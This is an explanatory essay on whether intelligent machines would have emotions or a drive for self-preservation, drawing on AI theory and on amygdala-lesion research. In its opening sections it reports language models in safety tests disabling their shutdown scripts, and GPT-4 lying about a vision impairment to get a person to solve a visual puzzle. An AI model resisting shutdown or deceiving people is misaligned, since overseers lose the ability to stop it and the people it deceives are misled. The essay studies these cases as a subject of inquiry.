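# Whether an artificial intelligence must have emotions or a drive for self-preservation

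## What do intelligence, emotion and self-preservation mean here?

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask whether a machine that becomes intelligent must also develop emotions, such as fear, or an urge to go on existing. Some researchers argue that it need not, because emotions and the will to survive come from particular brain structures that evolution shaped, and an engineer can leave them out. It is easy to assume otherwise because people have all three. The evidence comes from neurology, the theory of rational agents and, more recently, experiments on working AI systems.

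The answer depends a good deal on what these words mean. A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery drives back to its charger, recharges and resumes cleaning. A rabbit runs from a fox. In safety tests, some language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have moved, renamed or replaced the script that was about to shut them down, then continued with the arithmetic problems researchers had set them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that most of the results for twelve other models may be evidence against this behaviour being widespread.

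Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, compares a robot vacuum cleaner, a rabbit and a language model in an essay for The Conversation, which the Romanian news site Digi24 reported on. The vacuum cleaner's recharging routine alarms nobody because its designers put it there. Evolution probably favoured rabbits that ran from foxes, but natural selection is a history of which traits spread, not an instruction to each rabbit to stay alive. A rabbit constantly rebuilds its own body, even when no fox is near. Every few days, it uses the food it eats to remake the gut lining that absorbs that food. A language model does not rebuild itself. Outside infrastructure keeps it running, and when it disables a shutdown script, it is continuing a task. Marshall concludes that an unfinished task can be enough to produce this behaviour, and that observers should not automatically read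 it as self-preservation.

There is a case for using "self-preservation" more broadly, to mean any behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged. A machine that can't be switched off is a problem for its owner whether or not the machine cares about its life, and Marshall himself grants that resistance to shutdown can be dangerous. This broader sense leaves the cause of the behaviour to be determined case by case.

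### Intelligence, emotion and drive

Intelligence here means the ability to learn about the world and find ways of reaching goals, whatever those goals are. This is close to the definition that Legg and Hutter drew from a collection of older ones in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006): "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They expected some researchers to object to it. Their longer treatment, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds that performing well across many environments is all that matters. A machine that reached its goals would count as intelligent whether or not something like fear helped it do so.

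Some definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection include scarcity, describing intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, or as making the best use of limited time. Legg and Hutter call this condition unnecessary or wrong. Someone who keeps it can more easily argue that intelligence needs emotion, because one of the main uses of emotion in animals is to save time.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses nearly the same notion of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He treats it as separate from an agent's goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal, as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any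 final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is about what is logically possible, not what is easy to build.

Definitions of emotion are far less settled. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review of 92 of them, together with nine statements from sceptics. Much of the difficulty is that people use the same word for two things. "Fear" may mean the state that makes a hiker freeze at the sight of a bear, or it may mean the hiker's feeling, the conscious experience that may accompany that state. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* includes both in its definition, listing subjective experience alongside cognition, behaviour and physiology. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs (2026)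 separates them in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*. For him, an emotion is a functional state that researchers recognise by what it does. Whether the animal also feels anything is a separate and much harder question, which he leaves open.

In Adolphs's account, emotions function as something between a reflex and a deliberate plan. Only a tap on the knee sets off the knee-jerk, and it only moves the leg. A tiger, a man with a gun or the mere expectation of either can set off fear, and the frightened person may hide, run or fight. Fear ranges from anxiety to panic, lasts for a while, pushes towards withdrawal and takes priority over slower deliberation. Adolphs remarks that anyone who had to think out a response to a charging tiger would be eaten. He adds that an engineer would put these same features into an artificial system to make emotions do their job, so his definition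 does not restrict emotion to living tissue.

Adolphs also distinguishes having an emotion from having the concept of it. A person can describe what frightens people and how frightened people act without being capable of fear, and he thinks a large language model likewise has only the concept.

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, drew a similar line in an interview, Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*. She said emotions usually involve feelings, but are also mechanisms that evolved in creatures with several motives to schedule action when goals conflict. Nobody knows whether a computer could have the feelings, but the scheduling can be modelled, and a program called MINDER models a little of it. It simulates a nursemaid with only two hands who has several babies to feed, watch and keep out of ditches. The program orders her actions according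 to whether each task is urgent, whether she can ignore it and whether she can resume it later. Boden calls this a model of certain aspects of anxiety, but doesn't suggest that the program feels anxious.

A drive is a built-in push towards some condition, such as being fed or safe, that needs no further reason. Hunger is the usual example. Adolphs does not count it as an emotion, because it is not about anything in the surroundings. The rabbit's fear and its drive to be safe work together, but the vacuum cleaner has a push towards a charged battery and nothing that resembles fear.

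### Four sources of self-preservation

Behaviour that keeps a system running can come from a drive, a final goal, an instrumental goal or imitation. A rabbit flees because of a drive. A robot vacuum cleaner's recharging routine is a drive only in the weakest sense, because the machine contains no reason for recharging. Its designers included the routine because they wanted clean floors.

A person who plans her diet and savings around living to a hundred has survival as a final goal and reasons about how to reach it, which is more than acting on an impulse. Bostrom thinks people often value their survival in this way, but that designers could make an artificial agent that does not have its own survival as a final goal.

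Such an agent might still protect itself for instrumental reasons. If it has a goal to achieve next week, it will often do better if it is still running then, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives" of AI. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist, whereas people can have an instrumental reason to do something, such as fill in a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it. He is right to object, and people often confuse the two.

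Imitation is the least familiar source of self-preserving behavior. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment and so could not solve a visual puzzle. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* suggests that this excuse was a statistically likely thing to write because the internet is full of accounts of how hard such puzzles are for people with poor sight. Stories in which people or machines fight for their lives are also common, so a model could imitate those too.

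### How developers make a language model

Developers start by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, on a vast body of mostly human writing. The network guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that predicts customers' writing well probably represents their emotional states.

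A second round of training teaches the network to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Developers cannot specify what the character should do in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that in the situations developers have not covered, the model draws on what it learned about people and fictional characters from its earlier training text.

This second round usually includes reinforcement learning. The system acts, and the training procedure gives the action a numerical score, called the reward, then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. The reward may come from human raters, from another model that imitates them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs.

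Rewards often arrive late (a chess program learns only at the end whether it has won), so many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Write V(s) for the estimate in situation s. If the system receives reward r and moves to situation s′, a standard method corrects V(s) in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive result means that things went better than the estimate, and V(s) goes up. A negative result brings it down. Reward and value are quantities in a calculation, and the names imply no pleasure. Nor does training on a reward guarantee that the finished system has that reward as its final goal. What training does is make behaviour that scored well more likely.

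### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about emotion and survival in machines often treat the following as one position:

- Intelligence does not produce emotions. A machine will not become afraid or angry merely by becoming more capable.
- Intelligence does not need emotions. A machine can be fully capable without them.
- A machine will not seek to survive unless someone builds that in.

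Someone can believe that intelligence requires emotions without believing that it produces them. For example, an engineer might think that a robot with several goals and little time will fail unless a mechanism interrupts it and sets its priorities, much as MINDER does for the nursemaid. She might also think that this mechanism won't appear just because the robot becomes more intelligent, so she is building one.

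Someone else may hold the reverse, that intelligence brings emotion-like states with it, at least when a machine gets it from human writing, but that the machine would manage just as well without them. Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, and they think a model can acquire these from human text without any developer intending it. They leave open whether the representations are left over from text prediction or are useful to the assistant, and this view assumes they are left over. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion, and they make no claim about experience. They found no lasting emotional state in the assistant's persistent activity, and persistence is on Adolphs's list. *Functional Emotion Without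 Character* (2026) treats the same results as evidence of emotion concepts and not of complete emotions, which seems the safer reading.

Bostrom holds a third combination of views. He grants that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, offspring or reputation, but he still expects many such minds to protect themselves in order to pursue whatever other goals they have. Omohundro describes his basic drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which reverses the claim that an AI will lack a survival drive unless someone builds one in. The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the same claim by appeal to evolution, saying that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns. His argument is weaker than Bostrom's because, as Marshall replies, even if AI systems did go through a process like natural selection, this would not settle what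 continued operation means for any one of them.

The phrase "unless someone builds that in" fits the vacuum cleaner, whose designers planned the routine, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes out its conduct line by line. A model might resist shutdown because it imitates people, or because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. A defender of the claim can answer that the developers did build the resistance in, through their choice of text and reward. But if "builds in" covers unintended results, the claim no longer offers any assurance about machines whose makers never meant them to preserve themselves.

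### What a brain injury can show

Much of the evidence on whether intelligence and emotion separate comes from people with brain damage. Seven parts of the brain come up repeatedly.

- The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and some authors treat it as the organ of intelligence.
- The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, combines highly processed sensory information with context and helps to produce states such as fear.
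- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hormones, hunger and body temperature and has a part in aggression and mating.
- The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and heartbeat, and one region of it, the periaqueductal grey, coordinates freezing and flight.
- The basal ganglia, groups of cells beneath the cortex, help to select and start actions and to learn from reward.
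- The insula, a patch of cortex folded out of sight at the side of the brain, tracks the condition of the body.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to weigh how good or bad an option would be.

Adolphs assigns emotional states to the deeper structures and emotion concepts to the cortex. But the cortex is involved in emotion as well as thought. It includes the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, conscious emotional experience engages large regions of it, and it can act on the deeper circuits. Researchers also disagree about whether any single emotion is located in a single structure. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* describes "structure-centric" theories that tie the amygdala to fear and the insula to disgust.

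A lesion is localised damage to brain tissue from disease, injury or surgery, and a lesion study examines what a person or animal can and cannot do afterwards. Its advantage over brain scanning is that it provides evidence about causes. A scan may show that a region is active while someone does arithmetic, but the activity could be incidental. If damage to the region leaves the person unable to do arithmetic, the region was necessary. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives this as the reason lesion studies still carry authority now that scanners are available. The method has weaknesses, several of which are described in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. It is hard to infer a general rule from individual patients, the method assumes that functions have locations, and injured brains reorganise, so an ability that survives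 may now depend on other parts of the brain.

A single case also cannot rule out the possibility that one ability is easier than the other. Suppose a patient with damage in one place has lost ability A but kept ability B. Both may depend on the same machinery, with B surviving partial damage because it is easier. Researchers therefore look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who has lost B and kept A. The two cases together are a double dissociation. In the standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, so researchers conclude that the two functions are relatively independent. This does not prove that the functions are separate modules, because distributed networks without separate modules can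 show the same pattern, as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes.

A double dissociation between emotion and intelligence would require one patient who no longer shows fear but reasons as well as before, and another who can no longer reason but still shows fear. These cases would be good evidence that an adult human brain can have either ability without the other. They would be weaker evidence that intelligence needs no emotion, because someone injured in adulthood has already spent decades learning with emotions intact. They would help least in determining whether intelligence produces emotions, because researchers can learn little from the loss of an evolved part of the brain about what might develop in a machine that became intelligent by another route.

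## Why do some researchers say intelligence brings no emotions or survival instinct?

People who argue that an intelligent machine would have no emotions and no urge to survive come from several fields. Jeff Hawkins made early handheld computers before he cofounded Numenta, a company that tries to reverse-engineer the neocortex. Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, and Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist. John McCarthy, who died in 2011, often gets the credit for naming the field of artificial intelligence. Their arguments differ in detail but share a structure:

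1. Intelligence is an ability to understand the world and find ways of reaching goals. It does not supply the goals.
2. In animals, emotions and the urge to survive come from other mechanisms, which natural selection built because they helped the animals' ancestors to live and reproduce.
3. Natural selection did not build AI systems, and nothing else in their making puts such mechanisms into them by accident.
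4. So an intelligent machine will have emotions or an urge to survive only if its designers choose to add them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. These researchers argue at length that intelligence is separate from goals. The conclusion depends just as much on whether something other than natural selection could accidentally give a machine an emotion or a survival drive, but they say much less about that.

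### A map has no destination

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he gives the example of a water bottle he has never handled. He expects the cap to turn one way, make a small noise and come off. If it turned the other way, he would be surprised and correct his model. He compares his model of the world to an architect's model of a house, which lets people work out the distance from the garage to the swimming pool before anyone builds either. A person can similarly use a model of the world to imagine where an action would lead.

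Hawkins says that in people, the neocortex learns this model. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, he describes it as a sheet about two millimetres thick and about the size of a large dinner napkin when laid flat. It knows almost nothing at birth, and he thinks every region of it learns in nearly the same way. He attributes emotions and basic behaviours to the midbrain, which reptiles also have, though many neuroscientists reject such a neat division between old and new parts of the brain. He thinks engineers should copy the brain selectively, as the Wright brothers copied the way birds twist their wings but used a propeller for thrust.

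His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) applies this to machines, using a division of the brain from his earlier *On Intelligence* (2004). Hawkins thinks the neocortex is like a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town but has no wish to go there, and which a burglar can use as well as a doctor. To show how the neocortex comes to serve a purpose, he writes an imaginary conversation between it and the older parts of the brain. The older brain registers hunger and calls for food. The neocortex finds two places nearby that have had food before. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where tigers live. The neocortex reports this calmly. The older brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases the stress hormone cortisol and other chemicals that steer the neocortex away from the plan it was considering.

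On this account, the neocortex tracks where the tigers are, but only the older brain makes the animal hungry or afraid. A machine built only on the principles of the neocortex would therefore recognize danger without fearing it. Hawkins concludes that it would not care if somebody shut it down or scrapped it, unless its designers had deliberately given it something like fear. He would not worry about unplugging even a conscious machine, and he points out that people switch off every night when they sleep. That comparison is weak, because people who go to sleep expect to wake up.

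The tiger example also shows that a neocortex on its own would lack motivation. Without hunger, nothing would start the search for food. Hawkins accepts this and says designers will have to give robots motivations so that, for example, construction robots sent to Mars don't sit idle. He also expects designers to add safeguards, much as some cars brake for an obstacle whatever the driver is doing.

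A useful machine therefore needs something to replace the older brain, and designers would struggle to write all of it by hand. Suppose a programmer writes an evaluator that gives finished shelters on Mars a high score, and the robot's plan includes sharpening a drill bit. The evaluator contains nothing about drill bits, so it has to learn that sharp ones are valuable because they lead to shelters, much as a value function would. After enough of this learning, the machine will pursue many goals that no programmer listed. One of them might be staying switched on, since a robot that is off can't build shelters. The map argument is convincing about a model of the world, but a complete machine also contains an evaluator.

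In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a nearly opposite view of the brain. He denies that there is a master algorithm for intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is a bundle of specialised programs, each good at one kind of problem and poor at others, which evolution kept because they controlled action in useful ways. These programs can conflict, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, terrified of falling, and still had to get himself somewhere safe. But he thinks people project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines that have no such history. A reader can therefore doubt Hawkins's single learning procedure and still accept that intelligence need not bring a desire for power.

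Tooby was confident partly because of what AI could do in 2015. He described its motivations as trivial and its actions as limited to jobs such as running refineries. He thought it would be insane to give machines strong desires and the power to act on them. Language models that can edit files and run programs, like those in the shutdown tests, already have some of that power to act.

### Horns, elephants and orangutans

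LeCun and Zador argue more from evolution than from anatomy. In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they call intelligence an adaptation like horns, sharp claws or flight. Horns can help an animal win a fight, but they do not create the desire to dominate, and LeCun and Zador say the same of intelligence. They suggest that people connect intelligence with the desire to dominate because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms instincts to survive and reproduce. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

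To show how much this association depends on our ancestry, LeCun and Zador imagine that humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. Females do not seek dominance, but males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

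The elephants are the better evidence, because the two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence but a great deal in how much they fight. But this is evidence only about dominance. A female elephant that never fights for rank still runs from danger, and so does an orangutan. LeCun and Zador expect machines to be both intelligent and indifferent to their own survival, and none of these animals is both. They could hardly have found one that was, since natural selection eliminates such animals. LeCun and Zador's argument about survival therefore depends entirely on the claim that AI did not go through natural selection.

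These researchers go beyond their premises when they say robots will remain under human command even in the worst case. A machine with no instinct to dominate could still be hard to stop if it were pursuing a badly specified goal.

### Why emotion would take a special effort

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, so he could ask whether an intelligent machine needed each one. Most machines that solve problems seemed to him to have beliefs. He considered love and hate unnecessary, although programmers could probably make a computer exhibit them. He thought that the problems people face largely determine how they think, so a Martian with similar problems would need similar ways of thinking. But he also wrote, without giving an argument at the time, that human motives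 seem to have many accidental features, which Martians might lack and programmers would not want to reproduce.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) argued that a robot would need to know a good deal about its own mind. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) listed some of what this involves, such as keeping a journal of past beliefs, observing its own intentions and being able to answer why it believes something. The list covers a substantial part of human consciousness, but he added that robots do not need a human emotional structure. He revised the 1995 paper until 2002, and the revised abstract extends the point to qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If some philosophers are right about qualia, he wrote, robots apparently won't need them to behave in any way that humans do.

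The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces the section of the 1995 paper in which he explains why he left out emotion. He was answering Sloman and Croucher, who argued in 1981 that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours.

According to McCarthy, people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time. Much of their reasoning is "nonmonotonic", which means that an extra fact can overturn a conclusion. A man who sees a friend's car outside her house concludes that she is in, but he would not if he remembered that she had lent the car to her brother. People's conclusions therefore depend on which ideas are conscious, and emotion influences which ones are. Anger brings to mind its target and ways to attack it. An angry person may reason quite well from those ideas and still reach a conclusion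 that he would reject when calm.

McCarthy thinks that hormones and similar substances select which beliefs become conscious by opening gates in the brain that admit whole classes of them. His example is a paranoid man who believes that the CIA is following him and influencing him by radio. The man can lose these ideas when he takes his medicine and regain them when he stops. His blood chemistry cannot contain a complicated theory about the CIA, so McCarthy infers that the brain stores the theory and the chemistry controls whether it becomes conscious. But the medicine might instead change how convincing the man finds the theory, rather than whether it comes to mind.

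McCarthy considered this mechanism entirely appropriate for animals, from which humans inherited it. A robot would have it only if somebody built it in. To do so, a programmer could store a number for the robot's level of fear and use it to help determine which sentences enter the robot's short-term memory. For example, when a robot nightwatchman with a low number hears a bang, it retrieves the fact that the bakery next door unloads its trays at this hour. With a high number, it retrieves only facts about burglars and raises the alarm. McCarthy thought this design was certainly feasible, but that a programmer could also build a robot with human-level intelligence without including the number.

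He also advised against including it. If a robot should react against harmful people, he wanted that reaction among its goals, where the robot could weigh it against the others. We call it panic when someone reacts to danger without weighing their other goals. He noted that in people a subgoal can separate from the goal it served, as when children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents and the ideas become independent of that aim. He did not want this in robots. The warning applies to self-preservation, since a robot that protects itself only to finish a task should stop doing so when somebody cancels the task. He also worried that humans, starting with children, would treat robots as persons if the robots were visibly sad, bored or angry, and he thought human society was complicated enough already.

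McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, is more generous towards some of these states. He expects robots to benefit from having something like hopes, but hesitates over fears. In humans a fear is not simply the opposite of a hope, because the hormones involved are different. A designer might be able to make it so in a robot, though McCarthy would not jump to the conclusion that anyone should. The same draft includes a formula for a machine that monitors its own condition:

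Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

The formula means that in situation s, the machine knows that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of this, but nothing in the formula makes the machine fear a low battery.

McCarthy's argument is strong for the programs he had in mind, which people write line by line, because such a program has no fear variable unless someone adds one. The argument is weaker for trained language models, since the emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude apparently formed without any special effort to create them. These representations still lack one feature of McCarthy's design, a stored number that keeps the level of fear over time.

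### Did AI escape natural selection?

LeCun and Zador are right that no AI system descends from creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. But reinforcement learning is also a form of selection. It selects among behaviours within one system, based on reward instead of number of offspring.

Natural selection favours survival almost everywhere because animals can hardly leave offspring without staying alive for a while. The reward used to train an AI has no fixed connection with survival. Training will tend to favour avoiding interruption if the system loses reward whenever someone interrupts it, but it will tend to favour stopping if the system earns reward for stopping when told.

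*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that AI undergoes selection but rejects the fear that it will want to dominate people. It argues that organisms became selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas AI systems are selected for usefulness to their users, which makes them submissive and sycophantic. Citing earlier work by Boudry and Friederich, the paper argues that nothing in the selective pressures or the learning algorithms would produce a desire for control. It warns instead that chatbots will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and so make them more extreme.

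This argument answers the worry about domination better than it answers the question of survival. A useful assistant finishes what it starts, and Marshall uses this to explain the disabled shutdown scripts. If he is right, selecting for usefulness can produce self-preserving behaviour in a system that has no desire for power.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases its account of competition between AI systems mainly on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, successors that resemble them, and some variants that leave more successors than others. It does not require cells or genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and the systems that companies and users prefer spread further. The *Overview* concludes that AI meets the conditions for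 natural selection and that this selection often favours selfish traits.

Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. For example, an AI might help people develop a more intelligent system whose workings they find harder to interpret. That counts as selfish because it reduces human control, whatever the AI was trying to do. Hendrycks's argument therefore doesn't depend on any single machine having emotions or a survival drive, and the spread of such traits would not show that any machine wanted to survive.

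One reply is that people do the choosing, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to life in the wild. Breeders wanted obedient dogs and largely got them. This reply is reasonable as long as people decide which systems spread, but weaker if AI systems take over designing their successors. If that happens widely, the traits of future systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and propagated their descendants. Biologists already have a mathematical theory of how selection shapes traits. Under Fisher's fundamental theorem of 1930, for instance, average fitness, or success in leaving descendants, keeps rising in the absence of mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt such results to AI, and it predicts that evolution among self-designing systems will be radically different from biological evolution.

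Selection among AI systems could also favour behaviour that benefits people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI systems, each consisting of a system and the successors that inherit its behaviour. Helping humans reduces a lineage's immediate reproduction but may leave humans better able to support AI. Lineages that do not help could also benefit from that support, so it is not enough to make helpfulness spread. Helpful lineages need an advantage that the others do not get, and selection favours no helpful behaviour if that advantage is targeted below a minimum accuracy.

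A mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can also do best in the model, because success is measured by growth that compounds over good and bad periods. In an invented example, a wholly self-directed lineage doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a bad one, so after one of each it has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its original size. A wholly helpful lineage grows by 5 per cent every year and reaches about 1.1. A mixed lineage multiplies by 1.5 in the good year and by 0.8 in the bad one, so it ends up largest, at 1.2, even though the self-directed lineage has the higher average yearly multiple. This can happen without any of the systems reasoning about human welfare. But the model describes possible populations, and it would take evidence from real markets to show whether today's companies and customers reward helpful systems accurately enough.

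Even if Hendrycks is right that AI systems undergo natural selection, the distinction between intelligence and goals survives, because he attributes selfish traits to competition rather than intelligence. Viruses, for example, spread very well without intelligence. Hendrycks, LeCun and Zador all hold that selection can produce self-serving behaviour, but they disagree about whether AI is exempt from it.

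There is still good reason not to expect human emotions in particular. Competition between AI systems would favour whatever helps them spread, which need not include anything like cortisol or a fear of tigers. A machine could come to protect itself in this way without feeling fear. Language models are a special case because they learn from the writing of people, who have emotions.

But an engineer who didn't design a system to preserve itself would still have to test the finished system to find out whether training or competition had produced that drive. None of this affects the claim that fear and intelligence depend on separate mechanisms in animals. Researchers can test that claim directly by studying people who have lost the capacity for fear through brain damage.

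## What do brain injuries that remove fear or motivation leave intact?

Some of the earliest evidence that brain damage can abolish fear comes from monkeys. In 1937, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed the temporal lobes, the parts of the brain beside the temples, from rhesus monkeys. According to *The 100 Most Cited Kluver-Bucy Research Articles*, the monkeys then failed to recognise things by sight, put objects in their mouths, overreacted to whatever they saw, became more sexually active and changed their diet. They also seemed to lose their fear, and *Safety Needs Mediate Stressful Events Induced Mental Disorders* notes that they approached frightening things as if nothing were wrong. Neurologists now call this pattern Klüver-Bucy syndrome. Doctors first described something similar in people in 1955, after temporal lobe surgery.

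The monkeys' fearlessness and their poor visual learning came from damage to different tissue, which answers the objection that a monkey that doesn't recognise a snake has nothing to be afraid of. Later researchers showed this by making smaller lesions. Monkeys with damage to only part of the outer temporal cortex became very bad at learning to tell new things apart by sight but showed no other part of the syndrome, as *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* recounts. They could still make distinctions they had practised for a long time, so their problem was with memory more than vision. In 1956, Weiskrantz found that damage to the amygdala made monkeys approach frightening objects, according to *Safety Needs Mediate Stressful Events Induced Mental Disorders*.

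### A woman who picked up snakes

A woman known to researchers as S.M. has severe damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, caused by Urbach-Wiethe disease, an extremely rare genetic condition that can harden and shrivel the amygdala. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) studied her at age 44 in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*. Her IQ, memory, language and perception were in the normal range, and her test results had been stable for two decades. But she was very poor at recognising fear in faces and at fear conditioning, in which a person learns to fear a signal that comes before something unpleasant.

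The researchers took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but she went straight to the snakes and held one for over three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, even though a shop employee kept warning her that they could bite, and somebody had to stop her touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

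Next they took S.M. to a haunted house in an old sanatorium, where she led a group of five women she had never met. The actors dressed as monsters made the other women scream, but S.M. smiled, laughed and tried to talk to the actors. She frightened one actor by poking him or her in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, though she was excited and compared the feeling to riding a roller coaster.

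S.M. also watched ten frightening film clips, mixed with clips meant to produce other emotions. She laughed at the happy ones and shouted in revulsion at the disgusting ones, but she found the frightening ones entertaining and asked for the title of one so she could rent it. She said most people would probably find them scary. In Adolphs's terms, she therefore has the concept of fear even though she lacks the emotion.

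For three months, she carried a small computer that prompted her three times a day to rate 50 emotion words. Over 156 entries, she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her deficit is mostly limited to fear, but it may be slightly wider, since guilt and shame are not obviously kinds of fear. They collected no comparable diaries from healthy people, who might also seldom report guilt or shame.

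People have held S.M. up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account. She remembers being upset and angry, but not afraid, and in many of these situations she behaved without any urgency. Feinstein and colleagues think she has been in so many dangerous situations partly because she has difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them. Living in a poor area with a lot of crime must also have contributed.

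S.M. resembles Hawkins's imaginary neocortex in that she knows a snake is dangerous but does not feel the danger. Her test scores support the claim that a person can be intelligent without this kind of fear. But if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, the pet shop visit counts against her, because she wanted to avoid snakes and failed to. An IQ test would not reveal this failure, because people take it in a quiet room where they face no danger.

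*Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage* gives IQ scores for three other people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, whose damage was limited to one part of the amygdala. They scored 97, 84 and 87, against an average of 88 for a comparison group with about as much schooling. The paper also reports that their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was better than normal.

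But these three may well feel fear. The disease does not make everyone fearless, and people with it have high rates of anxiety disorders and panic disorder, according to NEJM Clinician. The three people's scores show that this damage need not lower IQ, but they cannot show what a person is like without fear.

### Panic without an amygdala

Haunted houses and snakes are threats outside the body. The researchers later tested S.M. with a threat from inside it by giving her a single deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*, a review from January 2026, describes this as an established way to study panic. The gas makes people feel short of air and speeds up their hearts. Most people with panic disorder have a full panic attack during such tests, but healthy people rarely do.

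The researchers had good reason to expect S.M. to stay calm, because John Wemmie, the senior researcher, had found that in mice the amygdala itself can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear. But Feinstein and colleagues had suggested in their 2011 paper that panic caused by signals from inside the body would probably start in the brainstem instead.

S.M. panicked within seconds. *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) describes her grabbing at the mask and crying for help. After the mask came off, her whole body went rigid and her eyes were wide. About half a minute later, she began to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand. She said it was the worst feeling she had ever had. Two other patients with damage to both amygdalae, the identical twins A.M. and B.G., also panicked. All three described the feeling as completely new and panicked again when the researchers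 repeated the test. They stayed calm when they breathed ordinary air through the same apparatus.

Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked, and those three reported about as much fear as the patients. But while waiting for the gas, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up, whereas the patients showed no fear, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). The patients' brains apparently could not turn information from outside the body, such as the sight of a mask, into fear.

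Feinstein and his colleagues went further and suggested that a healthy amygdala may normally hold panic back. The results give this some support, since six of the 15 people panicked, including all three patients. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the six is 20 in 455, or about 4 per cent. But A.M. and B.G. are identical twins who share their genes and upbringing, so they are hardly independent evidence.

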